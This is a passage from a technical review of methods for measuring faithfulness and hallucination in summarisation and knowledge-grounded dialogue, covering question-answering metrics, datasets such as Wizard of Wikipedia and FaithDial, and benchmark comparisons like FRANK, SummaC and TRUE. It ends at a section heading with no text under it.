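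Rejecting a question lowers the score but does not show which words are wrong. In the rugby example, the article has no answer to "Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time?" The metric marks the answer "Ryan Hall" as unsupported, but Hall is the right player and the mistake, "Leeds Rhino", is in the question. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested how well these metrics locate errors and found that simple exact matching did better. They traced the failures largely to questions that repeated errors from the summary. Having people help to write the questions did not easily fix this, and they concluded that stronger models alone would not either. This weakens one of the approach's main supposed advantages, that a user can read the questions and answers to see what is wrong.

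### Speed and later versions

Generating and answering so many questions is slow. Laban and colleagues timed several metrics on 503 news articles with one graphics processor. FEQA processed 34 documents a minute and QuestEval 23, compared with about 430 for SummaC. At those rates, scoring one summary for each of the 11,334 articles in the XSum test set would take more than eight hours with QuestEval and less than half an hour with SummaC. Generating fewer questions might save time, since QAGS generates 100 and uses only 20. When Scialom and colleagues generated one version of each question instead of 20, QuestEval's average correlation fell only from 0.356 to 0.344.

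QUALS, a faster metric described by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, drops the answering step. A single model generates $M$ questions with their answers from the summary $y$. The metric then compares how probable the same model finds each pair given the source $x$ and given the summary:

$$\text{QUALS}(x, y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{(q, a)} \big(LL_x(q, a) - LL_y(q, a)\big)$$

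$LL$ is the average log-likelihood of the words in the question and answer. The score is near zero if the source makes the pair as probable as the summary does, and negative if the source makes it less probable.

More recent versions replace the specialised models with general language models. *PlainQAFact* (2025), a metric for plain-language summaries of biomedical research, uses GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 to pick the phrases to ask about. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) has a language model write yes-or-no questions from the summary and answer them, though it warns that the model may hallucinate in either step. A yes-or-no question can include the whole claim, as in "Did a coal mine in South Yorkshire collapse?", so it no longer presupposes the false part. This makes the check much the same as asking whether the source entails the claim.

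## How is faithfulness measured in dialogue?

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system receives a conversation and a passage, and its next reply should be based on that passage. (Dialogue summarisation is a different task, in which the conversation itself is the source.) A news summary consists almost entirely of factual statements, but a reply may also contain opinions, small talk and questions, and may draw on earlier turns as well as the passage.

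*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which someone wants to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks. The source passage defines surfing as riding the face of a moving wave. The reply begins "I absolutely love to surf", paraphrases the definition and asks whether there are many sharks nearby. Only the paraphrase follows from the passage. The mention of sharks comes from the previous turn, the question states no fact, and the speaker's love of surfing can't be checked against an encyclopedia.

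This reply fails if faithfulness means that the passage must entail everything in the reply. Researchers have disagreed on whether such a reply should fail. Some count opinions as hallucinations and others leave them out, which greatly changes the hallucination rates they report.

### Wizard of Wikipedia

Most of this research builds on one collection of conversations, *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers talked in pairs, with one playing the "apprentice", a curious learner, and the other the "wizard", an expert. Before each reply, a search program showed the wizard the first paragraphs of seven Wikipedia articles related to the last two turns, along with the first ten sentences of the article on the conversation's topic. The wizard clicked on the most relevant sentence, or on "no sentence used", and then wrote a reply.

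The collection has 22,311 conversations, averaging nine turns, on 1,365 topics such as Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Dinan and colleagues wanted to train systems to play the wizard. They told the wizards to present their knowledge in a fun and engaging way and not just repeat it. This makes the conversations livelier, but it also encourages people to add information that isn't in the chosen sentence.

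### Hallucinations in the human replies

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, checked how often the human replies in such collections go beyond their passages. Besides Wizard of Wikipedia, they examined CMU-DoG, which consists of conversations about films, and TopicalChat, whose passages come from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. Two linguists labelled 200 randomly chosen training replies from each. They used five labels:

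- "Entailment" means that the passage fully supports the reply.
- "Hallucination" means that it does not support the reply, even if the reply is true.
- "Partial hallucination" is a mixture of supported and unsupported content.
- "Generic" covers replies such as "Sounds good".
- "Uncooperative" covers replies that the passage supports but that do not fit the conversation.

Of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies that linguists labelled, 19.7% were hallucinations and 42.3% were partial hallucinations, 62% in all. Only 24.1% were both supported and cooperative. The linguists agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. Crowd workers labelled another 4,000 replies from the same collection and found a higher hallucination rate, 74.4%.

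These rates include opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which count as hallucinations under the labelling rules. They were the most common kind of hallucinated content in every collection, at 51% on Wizard of Wikipedia, 56% on CMU-DoG and 62% on TopicalChat. Probably far fewer than 62% of replies, therefore, make an unsupported claim about the world.

For each collection, the linguists also labelled 200 replies from each of three systems trained on it. GPT-2 is a general language model from 2019. DoHA, based on BART, processes the passage and the conversation separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with control codes to steer it towards objective statements that the passage supports. The table gives the share of replies with a full or partial hallucination.

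| | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. The evidence for this is good in the case of GPT-2, whose hallucination rate was 15 to 19 points above that of the human replies on all three collections. DoHA's gap on Wizard of Wikipedia was only 6.5 points, which could be due to chance with samples of 200.

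On Wizard of Wikipedia, 42% of CTRL's replies were uncooperative, despite its apparent success. Most of these copied large parts or all of the passage, regardless of what the other person had said. Only 19.5% of CTRL's replies were both supported and cooperative, a smaller share than among the human replies. As with summaries, a system can become more faithful just by copying.

### Editing the training data

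The FaithDial project tested whether better data would help. Ten trained crowd workers went through 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations and rewrote the wizard's replies wherever the passage did not support them. They had to paraphrase the passage rather than copy it, and have the wizard admit ignorance when the passage did not answer the question. They changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. They also changed 28.1% of the other speaker's turns, mostly because a turn no longer made sense after the new reply.

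In the edited surfing conversation, the wizard says it cannot surf because it is only a "virtual bot", then explains what surfers do. The passage does not say that the speaker is a bot either, so even this edited reply breaks the strict rule. Three new workers judged 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful. The figure for the original replies was 20.9%.

Dziri and colleagues then trained T5 on the edited conversations and compared it with T5 trained on unedited ones. Three people judged each of 200 replies per system. The table shows the share of replies they called hallucinated.

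| Test conversations | T5 trained on unedited data | T5 trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 23.2% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 24.2% |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% (TopicalChat) | 41.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% (CMU-DoG) | 48.4% |

The improvement carried over to TopicalChat and CMU-DoG, although FaithDial contains no conversations from either. Raters also found the replies more engaging on the FaithDial test, with an average of 2.33 on a four-point scale, up from 1.72, but on TopicalChat engagement fell from 2.56 to 2.20.

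These results suggest that both the data and the models cause hallucinations. Training on the edited data removed more than half of the hallucinations on the FaithDial test set, but T5 still hallucinated in 23% of its replies, about four times the 5.6% rate in the edited data. Adding a training objective that taught T5 to tell faithful replies from altered ones lowered the rate only slightly, to 19.9%.

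### Retrieval as a remedy

A system that is given no passage has to rely on what it learned in training. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) adds a search component to such a system. The component turns the conversation into a vector, compares it with stored vectors for passages from all of Wikipedia, and sends the passages with the closest vectors to BART, which generates the reply.

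They tried several ways of combining the passages. In RAG-Token, the probability of a reply $y$ to the conversation $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{l} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_l \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight that the search component gives to passage $z$, and $y_l$ is the $l$-th word. The sum is inside the product, so each word can draw on a different passage, and one reply can mix facts from several. RAG-Sequence avoids this by scoring whole replies, each based on one passage. FiD-RAG encodes the passages separately and lets the decoder use them all at once.

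Researchers from the lab that ran the study judged 100 replies per system, on topics absent from the training data.

| System | Passages | Some of the reply is false | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
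| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Retrieval cut the share of replies with false content from 68% to between 8% and 22%. Adding more passages made FiD-RAG less accurate. It may have done the same to RAG-Token, but the difference there is small for 100 replies. Most of the retrieval systems were somewhat less engaging than BART alone.

Shuster and colleagues call these false statements hallucinations, but they asked whether a reply was factually incorrect, not whether a passage supported it, so their 68% isn't comparable with the 62% for human replies on Wizard of Wikipedia. Two replies about the footballer Thierry Henry show the difference. BART without retrieval said that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams, both false. FiD-RAG said that he was the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers copied Wikipedia,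 but he had left the job by the time they published.

Retrieval also solves only part of the problem. It helps a system that lacks the relevant facts, but 81% of GPT-2's replies contained hallucinations even though the right passage was already in its input.

Shuster and colleagues also propose an automatic measure, Knowledge F1, which counts the words that a reply shares with the passage the human wizard used. It agreed with the human judgements better than word overlap with the human reply did. When RAG-Token was given 25 passages instead of 5, its replies shared more words with the human replies but fewer with the wizard's passage, and the judges found more false statements.

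### How Q² scores a reply

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, adapted the question-answering metrics used for summaries to dialogue, where personal remarks have to be left out. Q² works as follows:

1. Mark every name and noun phrase in the reply. Each one is an expected answer.
2. Generate five questions for each expected answer, using T5 trained on SQuAD.
3. Answer each question from the reply itself, and discard it if the result differs from the expected answer. Also discard questions whose subject is "I" or "you" and questions that contain "my" or "your". Keep the highest-ranked remaining question for each expected answer.
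4. Answer the remaining questions from the passage. The answering model can also report that there is no answer.
5. Compare the two answers. An exact match scores 1 and a missing answer scores 0. In all other cases, an entailment model takes the question with the passage's answer as the premise, and the question with the reply's answer as the hypothesis. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral verdict gets the token-level F1 of the two answers.
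6. Average the scores. If no question has survived, use the entailment model on the whole reply and passage, with 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

The entailment step helps when two answers mean the same thing in different words, such as "LA" and "Los Angeles".

In one published example, the passage says that the giant panda is "a conservation reliant vulnerable species". The system replies that it isn't sure, but it does know that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² picks "vulnerable species" from the reply and generates the question "What are they reliant on?" The answer from the passage is "conservation", so the question scores 0. The reply reuses the passage's words but changes how they relate. Saying it isn't sure does not affect the score for this question.

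The filter for personal remarks does not always work. Another reply says "purple is my favorite color" and then correctly places purple between red and blue. One of its two questions was "What is purple?", with "my favorite color" as the expected answer. The filter checks only the question for "my", so this question passed. The passage gives a different answer, so a faithful reply loses up to half its score.

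Pronouns that refer to earlier turns are also a problem, because questions about replies that contain them often fail the filter. Honovich and colleagues mention the reply "he won an album of his own in 2015", where only the conversation shows who "he" is.

### Testing Q²

Three of the researchers labelled replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations from two systems, dodecaDialogue and an earlier one by Dinan and colleagues called MemNet. They read each system's output until they had 150 consistent and 150 inconsistent replies. They skipped consistent replies that were only small talk, and chose inconsistent ones that were clear, coherent and difficult. They then labelled the other system's reply to each conversation, for a total of 1,088 replies. Agreement on a sample of 100 was high, with a kappa of 0.85. *TRUE* later pooled this dataset with others.

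The table shows how well three methods separated consistent from inconsistent replies among the 600 chosen in the first round. Each method classified a reply as consistent if it scored above 0.5. Half of the replies are consistent, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

| Method | Accuracy | Inconsistent replies caught | Consistent replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | 77.3% | 86.7% | 67.9% |
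| Q² with F1 instead of entailment | 73.1% | 91.0% | 55.2% |
| Entailment model on the whole reply | 65.3% | 83.7% | 46.8% |

Q² caught only slightly more errors than the entailment model did, and most of its advantage came from accepting more of the consistent replies. This makes sense for dialogue, because a passage cannot entail a remark like "I love that band". An entailment model tends to label a reply with such a remark neutral, and neutral counted as inconsistent in this comparison. Q² can skip the remark and check the rest of the reply.

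The ability to return "no answer" also matters a great deal. For dodecaDialogue, the passage had no answer to 55% of the questions for inconsistent replies, compared with 15% for consistent ones. For MemNet, the figures were 62% and 10%.

The difference between Q² and plain entailment would probably be smaller in ordinary conversation. When Q² has no valid question for a reply, it uses the entailment model's result as its score. This happened for only 6% to 8% of the selected replies, but for about 20% of a random sample. Honovich and colleagues also used an arbitrary threshold of 0.5 and did not tune it for any of the methods.

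### BEGIN and the effect of word overlap

A larger test, BEGIN (the Benchmark for Evaluation of Grounded Interaction), followed in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021). Its first version had five labels: entailment, contradiction, hallucination, off-topic and generic. Annotators in a pilot study could not reliably separate contradictions, hallucinations and off-topic replies, so the final version merges these into "not attributable" and has two other labels, "fully attributable" and "generic". Annotators judge a reply only against the passage, and personal stories and opinions count as unsupported.

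The final version of BEGIN has 12,288 replies from GPT-2, T5, DoHA and a T5-based version of CTRL. Dziri and colleagues trained each system separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. By majority vote of three annotators, about 70% of the replies were not attributable to the source passage, 24% were fully attributable and 6% were generic. One of the worst replies says that Ringo Starr created *Pokémon* and George Carlin directed it, while the source passage mentions that they narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*.

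BEGIN tests whether metrics can tell unfaithful replies from faithful ones. The metrics, which include BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, Q² and several entailment models, all compare the reply with the source passage. On average, Q² and each of the overlap and similarity metrics scored attributable replies higher than unattributable ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped a good deal.

To see what affected the metrics' scores, Dziri and colleagues sorted the replies by density, the average length of the word sequences that a reply copies from its passage. For all the overlap and similarity metrics and for Q², unattributable replies that copied a lot scored higher on average than attributable replies phrased in new words. Entailment models likewise tended to accept unsupported replies that copied from the passage and to reject supported paraphrases. Among replies that copied little, only Q² still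 clearly separated attributable from unattributable ones.

An honest "I'm not sure about this topic" is usually better than an invented fact, but generic replies like this typically scored lower than unattributable ones on the overlap and similarity metrics. Q² scores did not separate the two groups. A developer who chose systems by these scores could favour one that invents facts over one that says it is unsure.

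The metrics also did worse on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, where the overlap and similarity metrics and Q² gave attributable and unattributable replies nearly the same scores. Dziri and colleagues attribute the drop to longer passages, which average 215 words in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia. This is plausible, since entailment models had similar trouble with long news articles, but the three datasets also differ in topic and style.

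The results for entailment models look worse than they should. The best model reached an average F1 of only 46% across the three labels, and a T5 model trained on MNLI reached 35%. For the MNLI model, Dziri and colleagues mapped "neutral" to "generic" and "contradiction" to "not attributable". Most added information is neutral in the entailment sense, so a model that correctly labelled an invented detail neutral was marked wrong. The finding about copying is more convincing because it also holds for metrics that did not depend on this mapping.

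### Fact-checking replies with DialFact

BEGIN and Q² compare a reply with a passage that is assumed to be the right one. In *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021), systems must instead check replies against all of Wikipedia. A system has to decide whether a reply contains a checkable claim, find the evidence, and label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. This is closer to testing factuality than to testing faithfulness to a given source.

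Their example is a conversation about Ireland. The reply "I haven't been but want to!" contains no factual claim to check. The evidence shown supports a reply that places Ireland in the north Atlantic and refutes one that places it in the north Pacific. It is not enough to support or refute a reply that calls Ireland the most popular tourist location in Europe.

The dataset has 22,245 claims based on Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. People wrote about half of them, and programs generated the rest, for instance by swapping names or adding "not". Gupta and colleagues kept only the generated claims that were hardest for existing models to classify. Annotators often disagreed about whether a reply contained a checkable claim, and their agreement had an alpha of only 0.49. One difficult case was "Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time", which could be read as either an opinion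 or a checkable claim.

Gupta and colleagues trained a model on artificially altered Wizard of Wikipedia replies. It labelled 69.2% of the claims correctly when given the right evidence, but only 51.6% with evidence from a search. Word overlap caused errors here too. In one reply, biathlon combines two sports into an event called the cross-country ski race, but according to the evidence it combines cross-country skiing and rifle shooting. Three of the six models tested labelled the reply as supported.

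Researchers were still using DialFact in 2026. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that 42% of DialFact's claims contain a pronoun. When pronouns were replaced with names, a keyword search found 76.5% of the relevant evidence, up from 73.9%. But a program may insert the wrong name and so change the claim. Park and Zubiaga cite a 2023 experiment in which such replacements improved the search but lowered the accuracy of the final labels from 44.1% to 42.7%. Their method accepts a rewritten claim only if it scores well enough on a check that combines entailment in both directions with similarity of meaning.

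### Automatic scores on FaithDial, and an LLM judge

FaithDial also introduced a metric, a classifier called FaithCritic. Its training data uses original Wizard of Wikipedia replies as examples of hallucination and mostly edited replies as examples of faithfulness. The table compares its classifications on the FaithDial test set with human judgments and Q² results.

| | T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 trained on FaithDial |
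|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, according to people | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Hallucinated, according to FaithCritic | 46.5% | 4.3% |
| Q² score (higher is better) | 75.2 | 79.5 |

All three favour the model trained on FaithDial but differ on how much better it is. FaithCritic flags fewer than a fifth as many hallucinations in its replies as people found. One likely reason is that the classifier has partly learned to recognise the style of the edited replies, which a model trained on them would imitate. Q² scores improve only slightly, although people saw hallucinations fall by more than half. Dziri and colleagues suggest that Q² misses partial hallucinations, since a reply with one invented detail can still answer most questions correctly.

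In *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (August 2026), Ali, Zoabi and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large language model. They worked mainly on systems that describe images, using a method that adjusts a model's weights to weaken internal patterns associated with hallucination. In a side experiment, they applied the method to Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes by refining a whole text in several passes, and tested the result on FaithDial.

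When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply was grounded, the adjustment reduced the share of replies labeled hallucinated from 93% to 50%. The share fell much less according to FaithCritic on the full test set, from 86% to 75%.

The two judges applied different rules. FaithDial's definition requires the passage to support the reply, but the prompt for Claude also allowed facts from earlier in the conversation and small talk with no factual content. Those looser rules suit dialogue better, but they also mean Claude's rates can't be compared with the human ones from 2022. The prompt also had Claude count broken or repetitive text as hallucination, so part of the improvement may come from more fluent writing. Ali and colleagues report no human ratings of the same replies, so it is unclear whether Claude or FaithCritic gives the better estimate.

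## Which metrics held up when they were compared on common data?

QAGS and FEQA, two question-answering metrics from 2020, each correlated better with human judgements than other metrics did in its developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues reported a substantial lead for QAGS, and *FEQA* reported a significant one for its metric, especially on summaries that rewrite their source heavily. In 2021 Pagnoni and colleagues ran both metrics on the 2,250 labelled summaries of the FRANK collection. QAGS had a correlation of 0.06 with the human judgements, and FEQA had 0.00.

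### Why pooled data flatters a metric

FRANK combines summaries from CNN/DailyMail, 43% of which are labelled as containing errors, with summaries from XSum, 92% of which are. Any score that tends to be higher on CNN/DailyMail will therefore correlate with the human judgements, even a count of sentences, since XSum summaries have only one. At those error rates, the source dataset alone has a correlation of about 0.51 with the yes-or-no label for whether a summary contains errors.

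Pagnoni and colleagues saw signs of this when they plotted FEQA and FactCC scores against the human judgements. For both metrics, a line fitted to all the data was much steeper than the lines fitted to each system's summaries. For FEQA, the lines for single systems were almost flat.

They therefore used partial correlation, which removes the effect of a third variable. If $M$ is the metric's score, $H$ is the human score and $C$ is the dataset (1 for CNN/DailyMail, 0 for XSum), then

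$$r_{MH \cdot C} = \frac{r_{MH} - r_{MC}\, r_{HC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{MC}^2)(1 - r_{HC}^2)}}$$

Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.45 with the human scores, which would look respectable in a paper. Suppose also that the dataset has a correlation of 0.9 with the metric and 0.5 with the human scores. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so the dataset accounts for all of the metric's correlation with the human scores.

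Pagnoni and colleagues controlled for the system as well as the dataset, which gives nine groups of summaries. This amounts to subtracting the group's average from each metric score and each human score, then correlating what is left. The result shows whether a metric distinguishes better summaries from worse ones by the same system. It leaves out any ability to distinguish good systems from bad ones, so it is more relevant to filtering one system's output than to choosing a system.

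### The FRANK results

The table shows partial correlations with the human judgements.

| | All data, Pearson | All data, Spearman | CNN/DailyMail, Pearson | XSum, Pearson | XSum, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
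| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The paper's text gives BERTScore precision a Spearman correlation of 0.35, but its table has 0.24.

All of these correlations are low. Even the highest Pearson correlation, 0.27, means the metric accounts for only about 7% of the variation in human scores within the groups. BERTScore did better here than in earlier studies partly because Pagnoni and colleagues compared the summary with the article instead of with the reference summary, so precision measures how well each summary word matches some word in the article. Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020) also found in *FFCI* that this kind of comparison was more reliable for faithfulness than question answering.

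On XSum, BERTScore precision ranks first by Pearson correlation, and DAE ranks first by Spearman correlation. Only about 80 of the 1,000 XSum summaries were free of errors, so the correlations depend heavily on how each metric scored those few.

Pooling can't fully explain why QAGS did so much worse than in its developers' tests. Wang and colleagues reported the two datasets separately, and their correlation on CNN/DailyMail was 0.545, compared with 0.13 in the FRANK test. The FRANK test used 10 questions per summary instead of the standard 20, a change that weakened QAGS in its developers' experiments. DAE was also at a disadvantage, because it accepted only 128 tokens of article and summary combined.

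The metrics also missed different kinds of error. Pagnoni and colleagues measured this by leaving out one group of errors at a time and checking how much each metric's correlation fell.

- FactCC was the best metric for errors within a single statement, such as a wrong name or action. It was almost useless for errors in the links between statements, such as a pronoun with no clear referent.
- DAE was the best metric for those linking errors and also picked up the other kinds.
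- QAGS did best on errors within a statement, but its correlation with linking errors was negative. This would have hurt it on CNN/DailyMail, where such errors are common.
- BERTScore's correlation came mainly from statements that nobody could check against the article, such as added information. It was poor at catching wrong names and actions.

On CNN/DailyMail, the entailment metrics and QAGS also worked better on summaries by older systems than on those by pretrained ones.

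### Ranking systems in SummEval

Someone choosing between summarisers needs a metric that ranks the systems correctly, even if it misjudges many individual summaries. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) tested how well 14 general metrics do this, but did not include QAGS, FEQA, FactCC or DAE. They used 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency and three other qualities.

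The experts' agreement was poor at first, with an alpha of 0.41, but rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see each other's scores. The crowd workers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. For example, the crowd workers marked down the consistency of a summary that was accurate but repetitive. Fabbri and colleagues therefore used only the expert ratings. They averaged the scores for each system and compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient.

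| | Correlation with the experts' ranking for consistency |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-3 (shared three-word sequences) | 0.71 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.66 |
| Density (average length of the copied passages) | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 |
| Length of the summary | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.19 |

A coefficient of 0.71 means that ROUGE-3 put about 85% of the pairs of systems in the right order. This looks much better than the FRANK results, but density, which measures copying and doesn't check facts, did nearly as well. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that this is because most of these systems rewrote very little. Copying the first three sentences of the article earned an average consistency rating of 4.98, while the two lowest systems got 3.27 and 3.40. Ranking systems by how much they copy would underrate a system that paraphrases accurately.

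The small number of systems also makes the coefficients imprecise. A metric unrelated to consistency could easily have a correlation of 0.2 or -0.2 by chance, so the order of the top few metrics is weak evidence of which is best. BERTScore precision, the best metric on FRANK by Pearson correlation, is near the bottom here, but this test compared summaries with reference summaries and ranked whole systems.

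### Planted errors in GO FIGURE

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) proposed five conditions for a good metric. Its scores should lie between those of an unrelated summary and a correct one, and should fall as errors are added. This should hold for every type of error and every kind of text, and the scores should correlate with human judgements.

To test the first four conditions, they inserted one, two or three errors into reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and SAMSum, a collection of written conversations with summaries. FEQA seemed to pass, since its average score on XSum fell from 27.9 for the unaltered summaries to 15.8 for those with three errors involving names and other entities. ROUGE-1 failed because its average rose slightly, from 10.6 to 10.9, with three errors of other kinds.

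The reported correlations make the metrics look better than they are. Each one relates the number of errors to the average score at only three points, so any steady decline in the score gives a correlation close to −1, however small the decline. BERTScore's correlation on XSum was −1.00, although its average score fell only from 83.5 to 83.2.

On real summaries, nearly all the metrics failed to track factual inconsistency. Gabriel and colleagues labelled errors in 250 XSum and 250 SAMSum summaries written by T5, then correlated the level of inconsistency with each metric's score. A good metric should have a strong negative correlation. The best result was −0.17, for BERTScore on XSum. FEQA's correlations were 0.04 on XSum and −0.03 on SAMSum. Only two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, and one would be expected by chance.

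Gabriel and colleagues conclude that a metric should generate its questions from the source, as SummaQA does, instead of from the summary. The better version of SummaQA had correlations of −0.12 and −0.14, so the evidence is weak. In the QuestEval paper, by contrast, questions from the summary tracked faithfulness better than questions from the source.

### The SummaC benchmark

Laban and colleagues combined six datasets into one benchmark: FRANK, SummEval, the data from Falke and colleagues, the XSum data from Maynez and colleagues, the FactCC test set, and Polytope, a collection of CNN/DailyMail summaries. They reported balanced accuracy and tuned thresholds separately for each dataset. The name check in the table only looks for names in the summary that are missing from the article.

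| | Falke | Polytope | FactCC | SummEval | XSum (Maynez) | FRANK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | 53.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 56.8 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| FEQA | 61.0 | 57.8 | 53.6 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 58.7 |
| FactCC | 63.1 | 61.0 | 75.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| DAE | 63.4 | 62.8 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| QuestEval | 62.6 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 69.4 |
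| SummaC-ZS | 70.4 | 62.0 | 83.8 | 78.7 | 58.4 | 79.0 | 72.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 64.7 | 62.7 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 81.6 | 74.4 |

SummaC-Conv has the best average score, but no metric is best on every dataset. QuestEval was significantly better than both versions of SummaC on Polytope. On the XSum data, the simple name check beat every other metric except SummaC-Conv, probably because many XSum errors are invented details.

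FEQA scores more than ten points higher than FactCC in the FRANK column, but lower than FactCC in FRANK's own results. This is probably because Laban and colleagues used a single threshold for FRANK's CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries. At FRANK's error rates, a rule that accepts every CNN/DailyMail summary and rejects every XSum summary would have a balanced accuracy of about 76%, which is higher than FEQA, FactCC and DAE and at most six points below QuestEval. Some of the high scores in this column may therefore come from distinguishing CNN/DailyMail summaries from XSum summaries.

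Laban and colleagues built both the benchmark and the two metrics that scored best on it, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. QAFactEval later scored slightly higher than the best entailment metric, but that result also came from the metric's own developers.

### TRUE and the case for ROC AUC

*TRUE* covers more kinds of text than the other comparisons. Of its 11 datasets, five contain summaries, three contain dialogue replies, two contain claims to check against evidence, and one contains paraphrases.

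The paper argues against correlations because they don't show how often a metric will be wrong about individual texts, which is what matters when filtering output. It recommends ROC AUC, the chance that a consistent text scores higher than an inconsistent one, because it is easy to interpret and needs no threshold. Calculating ROC AUC separately for each dataset also keeps differences between datasets from raising a metric's result, except within FRANK.

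The table gives ROC AUC multiplied by 100. "ANLI" is the 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on the ANLI entailment dataset, and "word overlap" is the F1 score between the text and its source. The average leaves out the two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, because SummaC's entailment model was trained on examples from both.

| | Q² | ANLI | SummaC-ZS | BERTScore | FactCC | Word overlap |
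|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 87.8 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 84.3 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| SummEval | 78.8 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 61.4 |
| XSum (Maynez) | 68.7 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 46.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail (Wang) | 83.5 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 63.8 |
| XSum (Wang) | 70.9 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 49.5 | 64.9 | 51.1 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 79.7 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 87.9 | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Q² data (dialogue) | 80.9 | 72.7 | 77.4 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 65.9 |
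| DialFact (dialogue) | 86.1 | 77.7 | 84.1 | 64.2 | 55.3 | 72.3 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 89.7 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| **Average** | **80.7** | **81.5** | **81.4** | **71.4** | **66.7** | **63.8** |

In the main comparison, Q², ANLI and SummaC-ZS scored within a point of each other and about nine points above the next metric. Q² used 11-billion-parameter models to generate questions, answer them and compare the answers, and these models were much larger than those in its original version. Its lead over QuestEval, which averaged 71.4 in its published form, may therefore reflect model size as much as design. SummaC-ZS matched ANLI with a far smaller entailment model.

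Averaging the scores of the three best metrics raised the mean to 86.0. The gain came mostly from correcting errors that a single metric made. In 85% of the cases where the average was right but at least one metric was wrong, only one was wrong.

The dialogue results vary widely between datasets. On BEGIN, plain word overlap beat all three of the leading metrics, because the consistent replies share far more words with their passages than the inconsistent ones (average F1 of 0.55 versus 0.21). On the other two dialogue datasets, Q² did best of the metrics in the table, partly because entailment models tend to reject harmless personal remarks. One of those datasets came from the developers of Q², and Or Honovich was the first author of both the Q² paper and *TRUE*. *TRUE* also found many wrong labels among the texts that all three leading metrics misjudged.

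### Choosing a threshold without labels

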